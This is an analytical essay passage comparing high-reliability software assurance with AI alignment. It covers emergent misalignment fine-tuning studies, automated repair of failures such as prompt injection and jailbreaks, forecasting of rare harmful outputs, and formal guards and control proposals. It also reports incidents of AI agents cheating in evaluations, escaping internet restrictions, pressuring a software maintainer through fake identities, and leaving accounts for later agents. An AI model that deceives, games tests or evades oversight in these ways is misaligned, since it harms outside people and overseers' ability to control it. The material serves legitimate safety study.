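Mudgway (1983), in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*, describes what went wrong. Engineers first suspected that low voltage had tripped a switch. About a week later, they realised that they had written the new battery settings over the antenna-pointing settings. These were data that the antenna software used, although the update is often said to have overwritten the software itself. The antenna probably kept moving on schedule, but it no longer followed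 the Earth. NASA now dates the faulty command to 11 November, but the log in Mudgway's report is probably more reliable because engineers compiled it within months.

One of the lander's two receivers had already failed, and the other worked only through the same antenna. Unless that antenna pointed at the Earth, the lander could neither send data reliably nor receive a correction. In January 1982, controllers had added a fallback that made the lander transmit by itself if it received nothing for about two months. They had designed the fallback in case the last receiver failed, so it too relied on the antenna pointing at the Earth, and nobody ever detected a transmission it triggered.

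Engineers simulated the lander to work out where its antenna would point, and sent commands when the antenna might receive them. Three early sets of commands were invalid because the engineers had left out a required 256-bit sequence. In one later session, they sent 312 commands. The project gave up in March 1983, although JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) announced plans to listen once more on 5 May. Nobody established why the recovery failed. The lander's computer may have switched off, or the antenna may have stuck.

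*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, an essay about superintelligent AI, uses Viking 1 to argue that being able to send the lander updates didn't make it as easy to repair as a car on Earth. One update destroyed the means of sending more. The essay wrongly says the antenna pointed at Viking's orbiter, which controllers had shut down in 1980, but the error doesn't affect its argument.

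The argument is sound but one-sided, because remote commands had also let controllers recondition the batteries earlier in 1982, with some success. Parnas was right that software needs corrections in use, but each correction is a new program or new data that can itself fail the first time it is used.

### Rehearsals, backups and repairs

The most useful rehearsals involve the real system and leave time to stop. The Shuttle's countdown did both, so a defect that had escaped years of testing delayed the launch by only two days. Viking's simulation program might have revealed the overwritten settings if someone had run the battery update on it first and then checked the antenna. Missile defence would have had no equivalent of a countdown, because the enemy would have chosen when to attack.

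Some conditions are hard to recreate in tests even when there is no enemy. A vacuum chamber on Earth, for example, can't reproduce months of weightlessness. NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. According to the same essay, fuel vapours had probably leaked past a valve during 11 months of weightless flight and exploded when the engine restarted.

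A backup helps most when it doesn't depend on the thing that failed. The Shuttle's backup had separately written code, but it still needed the primary program to fetch its data. Viking's automatic transmission protected against a failed receiver but not a misdirected antenna. The lander could have kept a copy of its old pointing settings and restored them after a few weeks without contact. If the pointing was the only problem, this would have reopened the link without a command from Earth.

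People remember these cases largely because something went wrong. Suppose 1,000 systems enter their first real use and 50 of them fail. If writers remember 20 of the failures and only five of the 950 successes, their examples will suggest a failure rate of 80% instead of 5%. Another bias works in the opposite direction, because engineers mostly attempt what they expect to work, and sponsors cancel some of the projects most likely to fail. Estimating the true rate would require a list of all first uses, including the many uneventful ones that nobody wrote about.

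## Whether a trained neural network has defects that can be counted

When the Shuttle group found an error, engineers could point to the faulty line, correct it and add it to the defect count. A language model also runs on ordinary code with defects of this kind, but that code could be identical for a helpful model and a malicious one. The two models would differ in their weights, the numbers by which the code multiplies its inputs and intermediate results. A model can have hundreds of billions of weights.

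A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights. It runs the network on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A language model first learns to predict the next word of existing text. Its developers then train it on examples of good replies or on ratings of replies. They can later fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples.

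### What a defect count requires

The tank controller's division by zero was an easy defect to count. Everyone agreed that the tank should not overflow, the flaw was in one line, and a check for zero repaired it without changing anything else. Before the repair, the program failed whenever the sensor read zero. Defect density assumes a specification, a location for each defect, a repair that leaves the rest of the program unchanged, and a count that predicts failures.

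Ordinary software meets these conditions only roughly. A missing requirement cannot be traced to a line of code, a small change to seL4 could take a person-year to re-verify, and Knight and Leveson's student programs failed at very different rates even when they had the same number of defects.

A language model has at best a partial specification, because its developers can write some rules, such as never explaining how to make a nerve agent, but nobody has a statement that determines the right reply to every request. People can still test a model against one of these rules and count the failures. Suppose a model breaks the rule for 1,000 different wordings of the same request. In a program, correcting one line might stop all 1,000 failures, and we would count them as one defect. To count defects in a network the same way, we would need to find a part of the network that we could correct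 to stop all the failures.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered very slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. A classifier might label a photo of a dog correctly, then call it a cat after changes that no person would notice. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that such errors, though they look like bugs, arise because the network relies on patterns that also help it classify correctly.

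The researchers took a standard collection of small photos in ten categories, altered each photo slightly so that an existing network assigned it to a randomly chosen category, and labelled it with that category. Most of the labels looked wrong to a person. They then trained a new network on these photos alone and tested it on ordinary ones. It classified about 63% correctly, while guessing would have given 10%.

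The new network could have learned this only from faint patterns that people don't notice, so those patterns must also help to tell real cats from real dogs. Relying on them makes a network more accurate on ordinary photos but also easier to fool. Its developers can train it to ignore the patterns, but it loses some accuracy. We can call the vulnerability a defect if the specification says that invisible changes to a photo must not affect the network's output, but the network has no separate faulty part to remove. The experiment used image classifiers, so it is only indirect evidence about language models.

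### Narrow training with broad effects

The evidence from language models is more direct. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models on replies containing code with security vulnerabilities. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models then also gave toxic and otherwise harmful replies to general questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model for programming. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational.

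*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. The researchers then tried to repair the model by steering it towards honesty, which means adjusting the network's internal values while it runs. Depending on the version, steering lowered the misaligned share to 24.2% or 20.8%, which fixed only about half of the problem. It also overshot on honesty, leaving the model's score higher than before the harmful training.

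But emergent misalignment doesn't happen in every model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with over 200 billion weights. Stopping training earlier avoided it in most cases and kept over 90% of the improvement on the intended task. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) notes that, in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, training on insecure code causes it only in the versions specialised for programming. These findings are compatible with the Llama result above, which came from a single model trained on financial data.

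The damage from fine-tuning also follows a pattern. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that it varied between questions, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

Researchers disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), some think it strengthens a misaligned persona already present in the model, which they can locate as a few directions in its internal activity. Others blame the intent that the examples imply, or the training process itself. If the first group is right, misalignment can be located in the model, but one such direction could affect thousands of different replies, so counting directions would reveal little about how often the model misbehaves.

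A change to ordinary code can have distant effects too, but a programmer can search for every place that uses the changed variable. Nobody can yet do the equivalent for a change that shifts many of a network's weights at once.

### Repairing one kind of failure

Targeted repairs work to some extent. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) used an automated agent to reduce failures such as sycophancy and political bias by fine-tuning. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a later, larger study at Anthropic, in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to repair ten alignment failures in open models with roughly two to seven billion weights. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

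Three to five sets of test questions measured each failure. The score for each set was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the repair closed:

(score after repair − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.9 would close 75% of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across the sets, which is zero if any set doesn't improve. An automatic check rejected repairs that significantly reduced general knowledge, mathematical ability or the ability to follow instructions.

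| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed by the best repair |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States what it privately knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group drive its output | 60% |
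| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for an unneeded advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the given source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26% |

For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a set of questions that the agents had never optimised for, so the improvements did not come just from learning the tests. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised for only one set of questions, the result did not generalise. The percentages are probably a little high, because each is the best of many noisy attempts, typically 150 to 220.

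This resembles debugging in that people can name a failure, work on it and measure the improvement. But none of the repairs eliminated the failure completely. The model still gave in to false beliefs fairly often after the best repair for sycophancy, whereas the check for zero that the programmer added to the tank controller permanently prevented division by zero at that line.

It is also hard to know what else a repair changed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods might harm abilities they didn't measure, and that fixing one alignment failure can worsen another. For an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they therefore had the agent work on all ten failures together and rejected any method that made any of them significantly worse. In about 60 hours, the agent closed 65% of the safety gap using only about 2,400 training examples, while the version Anthropic released closed 72%.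 The researchers did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training.

A repair can also hide a failure from the usual tests. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work by Dubiński and colleagues on three methods that developers use against emergent misalignment. All three lowered the rate of misalignment, but what remained appeared only when the prompt contained certain cues, some of them harmless. A tester who left out those cues could conclude that the defect was gone.

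### What people can prove about networks

Researchers can formally prove properties of small networks. The best-known examples come from ACAS Xu, a system that warns unmanned aircraft of possible collisions. Its original design looked up advice in a table of about two gigabytes. Researchers trained 45 small networks to approximate the table in about three megabytes. Each network receives five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, such as a strong left turn.

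Each network has 300 hidden units and about 13,000 weights. A hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. This makes it possible to calculate limits on the output for a whole range of inputs. Take a toy network with one input x between 0 and 1 and two hidden units, whose output is

max(0, x) + max(0, 1 − x)

Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so a quick calculation shows only that the output is at most 2. If we split the range in half, then for x up to 0.5 the first term is at most 0.5 and the second at most 1, so the output is at most 1.5. The same argument works for the other half. The true output is always 1, and further splits would bring the bound closer to it. However, a large network may need an extremely large number of splits.

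In 2017 Katz and colleagues proved several properties of the ACAS Xu networks. One was that the networks they checked never advise that there is no conflict when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They also found inputs for which some networks violated other properties. These violations are defects in almost the ordinary sense, because a written property is false for a definite input. But the usual repair is more training, which changes the weights and invalidates all the earlier proofs.

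An international competition has compared tools for such proofs every year since 2020. By 2022 its problems included an image classifier with about 138 million weights, but the properties to be proved covered only tiny changes to particular pictures. A language model with 400 billion weights is about 3,000 times as large as that classifier and 30 million times as large as an ACAS Xu network. Faster tools may narrow the gap, but a proof also needs a precise definition of the property to be proved. The ACAS Xu researchers could define their properties in terms of distances and angles, but nobody has a formula for whether a reply is harmful.

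Aviation regulators have started to write separate rules for learned components. EASA's 2024 guidance covers networks that assist people or work together with them. EASA asks for "learning assurance", in which developers define the conditions the network will operate in, show that the training data represent those conditions, and test how well the network handles new data. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on a first regulatory proposal. The industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE formed a joint group to write a standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing and certifying such components.

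### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

Even without a useful defect count, testers can measure a model's failure rate for a stated operational profile, which is how often it fails in a defined set of situations. They don't need to know anything about the weights to do this. The usual problem is that a test might have only 1,000 queries, while users may send billions a day.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, reduce this problem by extracting more information from each query. A model's replies vary, so a query that produces a refusal today may produce dangerous instructions on the thousandth attempt. They call the chance that a query produces the behaviour its elicitation probability, p. Let Q(n) be the value of p that only one query in n reaches. They convert each p into a score

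ψ = −log(−log p)

Statistical theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a score falls roughly in a straight line. If ψ(n) is the score that one query in n reaches, then

log(1/n) = a × ψ(n) + b

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

Q(n) = e^(−e^(−ψ(n)))

(Their paper prints the second line with −b, which doesn't follow from the first.) They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n. With each tenfold increase in n, −log Q(n) shrinks by the same proportion. In this invented example, it shrinks by a quarter each time:

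| Queries, n | −log₁₀ Q(n) | Chance that the most dangerous query works | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 in 1 million | Test |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.375 | 1 in 2,400 | Forecast |
| 1 million | 2.53 | 1 in 340 | Forecast |

The test would probably show no failures, but according to the forecast, someone who tries a million different queries may find one that causes a failure after a few hundred repetitions.

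Small probabilities can also add up. If users send n queries once each, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

With 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance, this comes to about 63%, although no single query is dangerous by itself.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They also tested whether different instructions from a developer would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them on much larger sets. For comparison, they also made forecasts by fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table converts their average errors from powers of ten into factors.

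| Forecast | Typical error, highest ten scores | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the most dangerous query | 50 times | 250 times |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 6 to 7 times | 2,000 to 11,000 times |
| Chance of any failure, from 1,000 queries | 20 times | 320 times |
| Share of developers' instructions that lead to a misaligned choice | 11 times | 13,000 times |

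The average error was as high as 50 times because a few forecasts of tiny probabilities were off by factors of thousands. Most forecasts were better than that, and 72% were within a factor of ten. The method is clearly better than the bell curve and useful for deciding which risks to investigate, but it is far too imprecise to show that a system meets a strict limit.

The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers, but real attackers adapt to the model. Most of the tests looked for one specific sentence or keyword, because calculating its probability takes little compute. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to estimate very small elicitation probabilities more efficiently, which could supply better data for such forecasts.

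### Ten runs out of 122

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, measured a much higher failure rate by accident. On 28 July 2026 its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had been trying to solve a hacking exercise on simulated networks. In 10 of 122 runs (about 8%), an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

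In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created several false identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of actual harm.

The test conditions were unusual in that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the open internet or not to deceive people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the exercise's scope to solve it, but agents also misbehaved in runs without that mistake. AISI can't tell to what extent the agents believed their targets were part of the exercise.

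The 8% also combines seven models that behaved very differently. The second column below follows from the totals that AISI gives.

| Model | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 1 of 35 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 0 of 44 | 0% |

With 44 clean runs, the usual formula for tests without a failure supports only a claim that the failure rate is below about 7%. Even that claim assumes the runs were independent, and some weren't. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. When failures can spread from one run to the next, the number of failed runs is a less reliable measure of how often failures start.

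Another set of tests gave a different ranking. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is out of scope or against the rules. All five models tested cheated in hacking exercises. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of runs, four times its rate of unsanctioned action in the July incident. The two rates are consistent, because searching the web for a solution counts as cheating but harms nobody. They show how much a failure rate depends on the exercise and the definition of failure.

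The cheating rates are also lower bounds, because they include only what an automated monitor noticed. Asking the models didn't help much, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't help either. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions. Cheating can be harder to notice than a program that stops with the valve open, because the agent may appear to have succeeded.

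### Rushby and Bloomfield on assuring AI

John Rushby, who explained how airliner software is assured, has also studied AI with Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London. According to *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), developers in traditional engineering first analyse what could go wrong in the system's surroundings and set safety requirements, then verify that the implementation meets them.

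AI makes both hazard analysis and verification harder. Developers of a general-purpose model don't know where people will use it, so they can't analyse the hazards properly. Nobody understands in detail how the trained network works, so nobody can verify it as they would a program. Testers have to treat it as a black box, and Bloomfield and Rushby think random tests and simulated attacks give only "very low confidence". They add that strict safety targets require different methods, not just more effort.

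Their judgement is fair for a target such as one failure per billion hours, but too harsh for modest claims. A few hundred realistic runs can measure a 10% failure rate to within a few percentage points. They say there is no theory that leads "from something measured to something useful". The forecasts from small samples are an attempt at such a theory, but so far they are imprecise and apply only to familiar kinds of queries.

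Bloomfield and Rushby don't expect strong assurance for the network itself, so they recommend designing the rest of the system to compensate. They suggest adding a simple guard, like the monitor in Sha's architecture, or a second, separately developed system, though the two systems may fail together, as in N-version programming. They found almost none of this in the AI safety plans they examined in 2024, which relied mainly on weak tests and on adjusting the model.

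Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) also want developers to write down their reasoning in a form that invites criticism. They introduced this approach in *Assurance 2.0* and advocate steps in which the supporting claims logically imply the conclusion. Anyone can attach a doubt, called a defeater, and the developers must refute it or openly accept the risk.

In AISI's hacking exercise, for example, the claim could be that no agent can contact an outsider. Supporting claims could be that all agent traffic passes through a filter and that the filter allows only downloads from a short list of websites. A reviewer might add the defeater that one of those sites also lets visitors post messages. The developers would then have to block posting or remove the site, regardless of which model they were testing.

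AISI is now building finer network controls and monitoring that can block actions as they happen. If the network controls work, they give stronger assurance against contact with outsiders than a low failure rate in tests, because they don't depend on what the agent tries to do. Bloomfield and Rushby make the same point about nuclear power stations: a reactor can't explode like a bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material, and that argument is much stronger than a calculation that an explosion is unlikely.

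## The argument from assurance costs to AI alignment

Nobody can yet verify a large neural network as engineers verify a program, and the methods that made a few programs almost free of dangerous defects were slow and expensive. Some people conclude that aligning an advanced AI at the first critical try is hopeless. Their argument has four premises:

1. People have achieved near-perfect software only when it was small, changed slowly, had a precise specification and ran in known conditions.
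2. Advanced AI has none of these features.
3. Alignment has to be about as reliable as that software, and at the first critical try.
4. AI developers lack the time, the knowledge or the will to make it so.

The optimistic argument starts from the same record:

1. Engineers have achieved very high reliability whenever the stakes justified the price.
2. The stakes are higher for advanced AI than for any aircraft, and its developers can afford to pay.

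So they will probably pay, and it will probably work.

As stated, the first optimistic premise is false. The stakes of missile defence were extremely high, yet Parnas was probably right that nobody could have justified trusting the system Reagan wanted. The record better fits the premise that engineers achieve very high reliability when the stakes justify the cost and they already know how to specify and test what they are building. Much of the disagreement is about whether advanced AI is more like an airliner or missile defence.

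### The 2015 proposal to practise getting things right

*Learning to get things right first time* (2015), a forum post about AI risk, treats this as a skill people could train. Programmers would write code for a set task, analyse it as closely as they liked and submit it without running it. Companies might pay for the training, or teams could compete for cash prizes. The post mentions the Shuttle's coding standards as a good example of how to change code reliably.

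One programmer replied that he had cut his own bug rate sharply with about six months of moderate effort. The post's author thought that a method that halved the number of bugs would be worth knowing about even if it made programming twenty times slower, although few companies would want it.

Other replies were more critical. One objected that people can't write flawless requirements for anything complex, and another that the hard part is making a specification refer to human values at all. A third argued that engineers can turn a one-shot problem into a repeatable one by building a simulation, as the developers of missile defences do. A fourth argued for planning for failure, just as we build lightning rods and firebreaks because we can't predict where lightning will strike.

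The Shuttle record supports the critics more than the proposal. Its low error rate came from group inspections, a separate team of testers and a database of past mistakes. A programmer in such a contest would have none of these. The contest would also give programmers a clear task, while the worst errors in real systems often come from wrong or missing requirements. But missile defence is a poor example of the value of simulation, because a simulation includes only the enemy behaviour its programmers expect.

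An AI's first critical try would come after many earlier runs, just as the Shuttle's first flight came after years of tests of its code. The relevant base rate is therefore how often thoroughly tested systems fail at their first real use, which nobody knows. A later forum question, *Do we have a plan for the “first critical try” problem?*, uses the wrong base rate when it supports the pessimistic argument by pointing out that software very rarely works on its first test.

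### Size and change matter less than they did

The four features in the first premise don't all matter equally. Size was already a weak barrier, as airliners show. Now that AI systems can write and repair proofs cheaply, size and change matter less.

A precise specification and known operating conditions are harder to replace. Every strongly assured system described so far had both, and the worst failures usually came from a mistake in one of them. A general-purpose AI has only a partial specification, and its users can put it in almost any situation.

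An independent audit would cast doubt on the first premise if it found few dangerous failures in a large, loosely specified system that changed every week. A developer could undermine the second only by stating the conditions in which a neural network is safe and then predicting its failure rate in situations outside the tests.

### Achiam and Byrnes on written specifications

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued in 2021 that AI safety would succeed if people adopted the best practices of other engineering fields. In 2022 he complained that almost nobody in alignment wanted to "sit down and actually write a damn specification". He pictured hundreds of pages listing specific behaviours and error tolerances for each area of use.

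In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Byrnes (2026) replied that nobody could write such a document for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. He had worked from 2015 to 2021 at a firm whose engineers built missile guidance systems and part of the Parker Solar Probe. Those engineers knew exactly what a device had to do and in what conditions, and they could predict its performance from the properties of its parts. They took many measurements during tests and compared them with the predictions, because a mismatch might reveal something nobody had thought of.

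Suppose someone asks an AGI to found and run an innovative company. When Jeff Bezos founded Amazon in 1994, nobody could have specified how he should run a cloud-computing business, because nobody had invented one. An AGI would be valuable because it could do things that its developers can't describe in advance.

Byrnes still calls the engineers' methods the "bare minimum" for making something work the first time in a very new situation. His colleagues' device worked the first time in the sun's atmosphere, where nobody could have tested it. He guesses that a useful specification for an AGI would describe its motives rather than its actions, but he doesn't know how to write or test one.

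Byrnes rejects the objection that developers only need to specify what the AGI must not do. He argues that a clever system will find loopholes in the letter of any list. If it follows the spirit of the rules instead, he says, the single rule "Don't do bad things" should work as well as 300 pages. A commenter on his essay suggests using Nancy Leveson's methods for preventing industrial accidents, which start from the unwanted outcomes and the conditions that allow them.

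Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, gives the best case for long specifications. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he notes that American laws and regulations run to hundreds of thousands of pages and that courts settle contradictions among them. He wants an AI to follow its specification to the letter when it is clear, and otherwise to do what a jury of ordinary people would find reasonable. But he admits that nobody knows how to guarantee this, or how to find contradictions in a specification automatically.

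Byrnes is right that a longer list of forbidden behaviors doesn't make an AI obey it, but he underrates how useful the detail is for testing. Reasonable people disagree about which replies are bad, and testers can't measure a failure rate until someone has decided which ones count as failures.

His stronger point is that a success rate measured in one set of conditions may not hold in others. When a commenter proposed aiming for narrow goals, such as 99.99% success against certain kinds of attack, Byrnes compared this to a car that works 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry indoor track but might work 10% of the time on a cold, wet road. AISI's tests fit his worry, since the same model's rate of misbehaviour varied widely between exercises. If a model kept to its specification at a rate its developers had predicted, in situations they had never trained or tested it on, that would be good evidence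 against him.

### Learning from earlier failures

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding pessimist about AI, wrote the essay that uses Viking 1 as a warning. He argues that people can only experiment on AIs too weak to kill everyone, and that once an AI is strong enough to do so, they must rely on what they learned from the weaker ones. The two situations differ partly because only the first is safe. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether you can trust them with a billion, because a clever thief would return the ten.

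Three people had disagreed with his earlier writing on this. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, accused him of often conflating the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything about it from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano expected to learn a lot from trial and error. Sam Marks, another researcher, added that AIs may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers chances to improve their methods. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a similar point about takeover attempts, which developers might catch and study.

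In his May 2026 essay, Yudkowsky accepts that people will learn from earlier experiments on weaker AIs but doubts that they will learn enough. France learned a great deal from the First World War and still lost to Germany in 1940. If this doubt is his whole claim, the two sides disagree about how much of what people learn from weak systems will still be true of strong ones.

Events in 2026 provide some evidence for both sides. OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI then spent weeks strengthening its test environments and monitoring. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training again in September, after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, that model had been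 less honest about its actions than its predecessor and more inclined to continue without permission.

These failures were visible and survivable, as Christiano, Marks and Carlsmith had expected, and developers learned from them. But what they learned in July did not prevent the escape in September, and alignment got worse from one version to the next. That makes it harder to extrapolate from today's models to much stronger ones.

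Gradual progress helps only if there is some warning before things go wrong. Byrnes imagines people who fear that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere, so they test one at a tenth of the power, then at two tenths. These tests could be extremely useful if the air begins to react slightly at lower power, but they reveal nothing about ignition if it has a sharp threshold.

Developers could collect better evidence by listing the failures they expect from each new model before they train it. If most of the failures that followed were on the list, lessons from earlier models would seem to carry over well. Repeated failures of unexpected kinds would support Yudkowsky. Neither result would be conclusive, because a model that could deceive its testers might hide the failures that matter most.

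### How much error alignment can tolerate

The third premise assumes that alignment has to be nearly perfect. The Shuttle's software fell short of that standard, yet the Shuttle flew safely despite potentially fatal defects in the code. This was possible because most of the defects needed a rare coincidence to trigger them, and nothing on board was trying to cause one.

An intelligent adversary would deliberately look for flaws. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that malicious AIs will very likely find and exploit the weaknesses of any system that has no proof of safety. A toy calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an AI and its safeguards begin with 20 dangerous flaws, and developers have the same independent chance of finding each one before the first critical try. Each flaw they miss has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if this can happen only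 by accident, but is certain to cause one if the AI looks for the flaw and uses it.

| Chance of finding each flaw beforehand | Chance of success if flaws matter by accident | Chance of success if the AI seeks them out |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36% | 1 in a million |
| 90% | 82% | 12% |
| 99% | 98% | 82% |

Finding 90% of accidental flaws gives developers fairly good odds of avoiding failure, but they need to find 99% to have the same odds against an AI that seeks out flaws.

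The right column applies only if the AI aims to cause harm or someone uses it to do so. An AI that is aligned apart from occasional mistakes has no reason to search for weaknesses in its own safeguards. Near-perfect reliability is therefore much more important for containing a misaligned AI than for an AI whose errors are unrelated. It is also important to learn what misalignment usually looks like. If misaligned models mostly make clumsy mistakes that serve no common purpose, the third premise is too strict. If they behave well in tests and misbehave only when it would succeed, even a low measured failure rate would be weak evidence of safety.

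Some people hope that many AIs could check one another. A comment on Byrnes's essay compares a data centre where 99.9% of the AIs are aligned to an institution that works well despite a few unreliable staff. If three AIs vote and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being misaligned, the chance that a majority are misaligned is about 3 in a million. But copies of one model share their weights, so whatever misaligns one may misalign them all, and the chance could stay near 1 in 1,000. Even the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment often failed on the same inputs.

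Barak goes further and argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. He compares it to Kim Jong Un, who he thinks is one of the most misaligned people ever and who has dozens of nuclear weapons. The comparison is reassuring only if the AI, like Kim, faces others at least as powerful. But Yudkowsky expects that several superintelligent AIs would make a deal with each other and leave people out.

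OpenAI's leaders have raised a different problem with the third premise. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they think people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities went far beyond human understanding.

### Proving that a small guard works

Engineers made Boeing's helicopter safer by formally verifying a kernel that confined its unverified software. Tegmark and Omohundro propose a similar approach for AI on a far larger scale. An AI would have to attach a formal proof of safety to any program it tried to run or action it tried to take, and hardware would check the proof and block anything without one. The checker can be simple, and they mention one with 300 lines of code.

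Suppose an AI plans routes for a delivery drone. With each route it sends a proof that the drone will stay at least 500 metres from every airport on an official map. A small program in the drone checks the proof and starts the motors only if it is valid. The check doesn't depend on how the AI chose the route or what the AI's goals are. But the proof would still be valid if the map were out of date or the parcel contained a bomb.

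Tegmark and Omohundro would go further and avoid running neural networks in powerful systems at all. They want AI to discover useful methods and then rewrite them as ordinary code with proofs. They would start with nuclear weapons, biological laboratories and the chips that run AI.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a more general approach with three parts. A world model predicts what the AI's actions would do, a safety specification states which results are acceptable, and a verifier certifies that, if the world model is right, the AI meets the specification. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm.

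*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, identifies Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the most substantive critics. Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that engineers have known the practical limits of proof for decades, and advises people to be "extremely skeptical" of promises of strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that the approach only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather work directly on the specific threats that worry people.

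In reply to criticism like Dickson's, Omohundro has argued that complex systems are very unlikely to be safe by accident, which is reasonable. He has also argued that, by a theorem of Kurt Gödel's, every safety property a system really has must have a formal proof. This doesn't answer the critics, because the theorem covers only what follows logically from a formal description of the system, and they doubt that the description is accurate.

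The critics are right about the world model, but their objection is much stronger for some threats than for others. The requirement that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials is fairly easy to state formally, and Tegmark and Omohundro give it as an early target. They also want AI systems to refuse to output a biological design unless the systems can prove it safe for humans. That would require a formal model of how any molecule could affect the human body, which nobody has.

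Their forecast about the cost of proof has held up well. In 2023 they thought the two hard steps were writing the code and proving it correct, and that people would write the specification with help from AI. Three years later, AI systems do both for real software, and specification has become the bottleneck.

A guard proved correct would make the AI's size and messiness matter much less, so it is the best available answer to the second premise. Letting the strongest models attack such a guard for months would be a convincing test. Even if every attack failed, the guard would protect only against harms that someone had defined.

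### Safety cases for frontier AI

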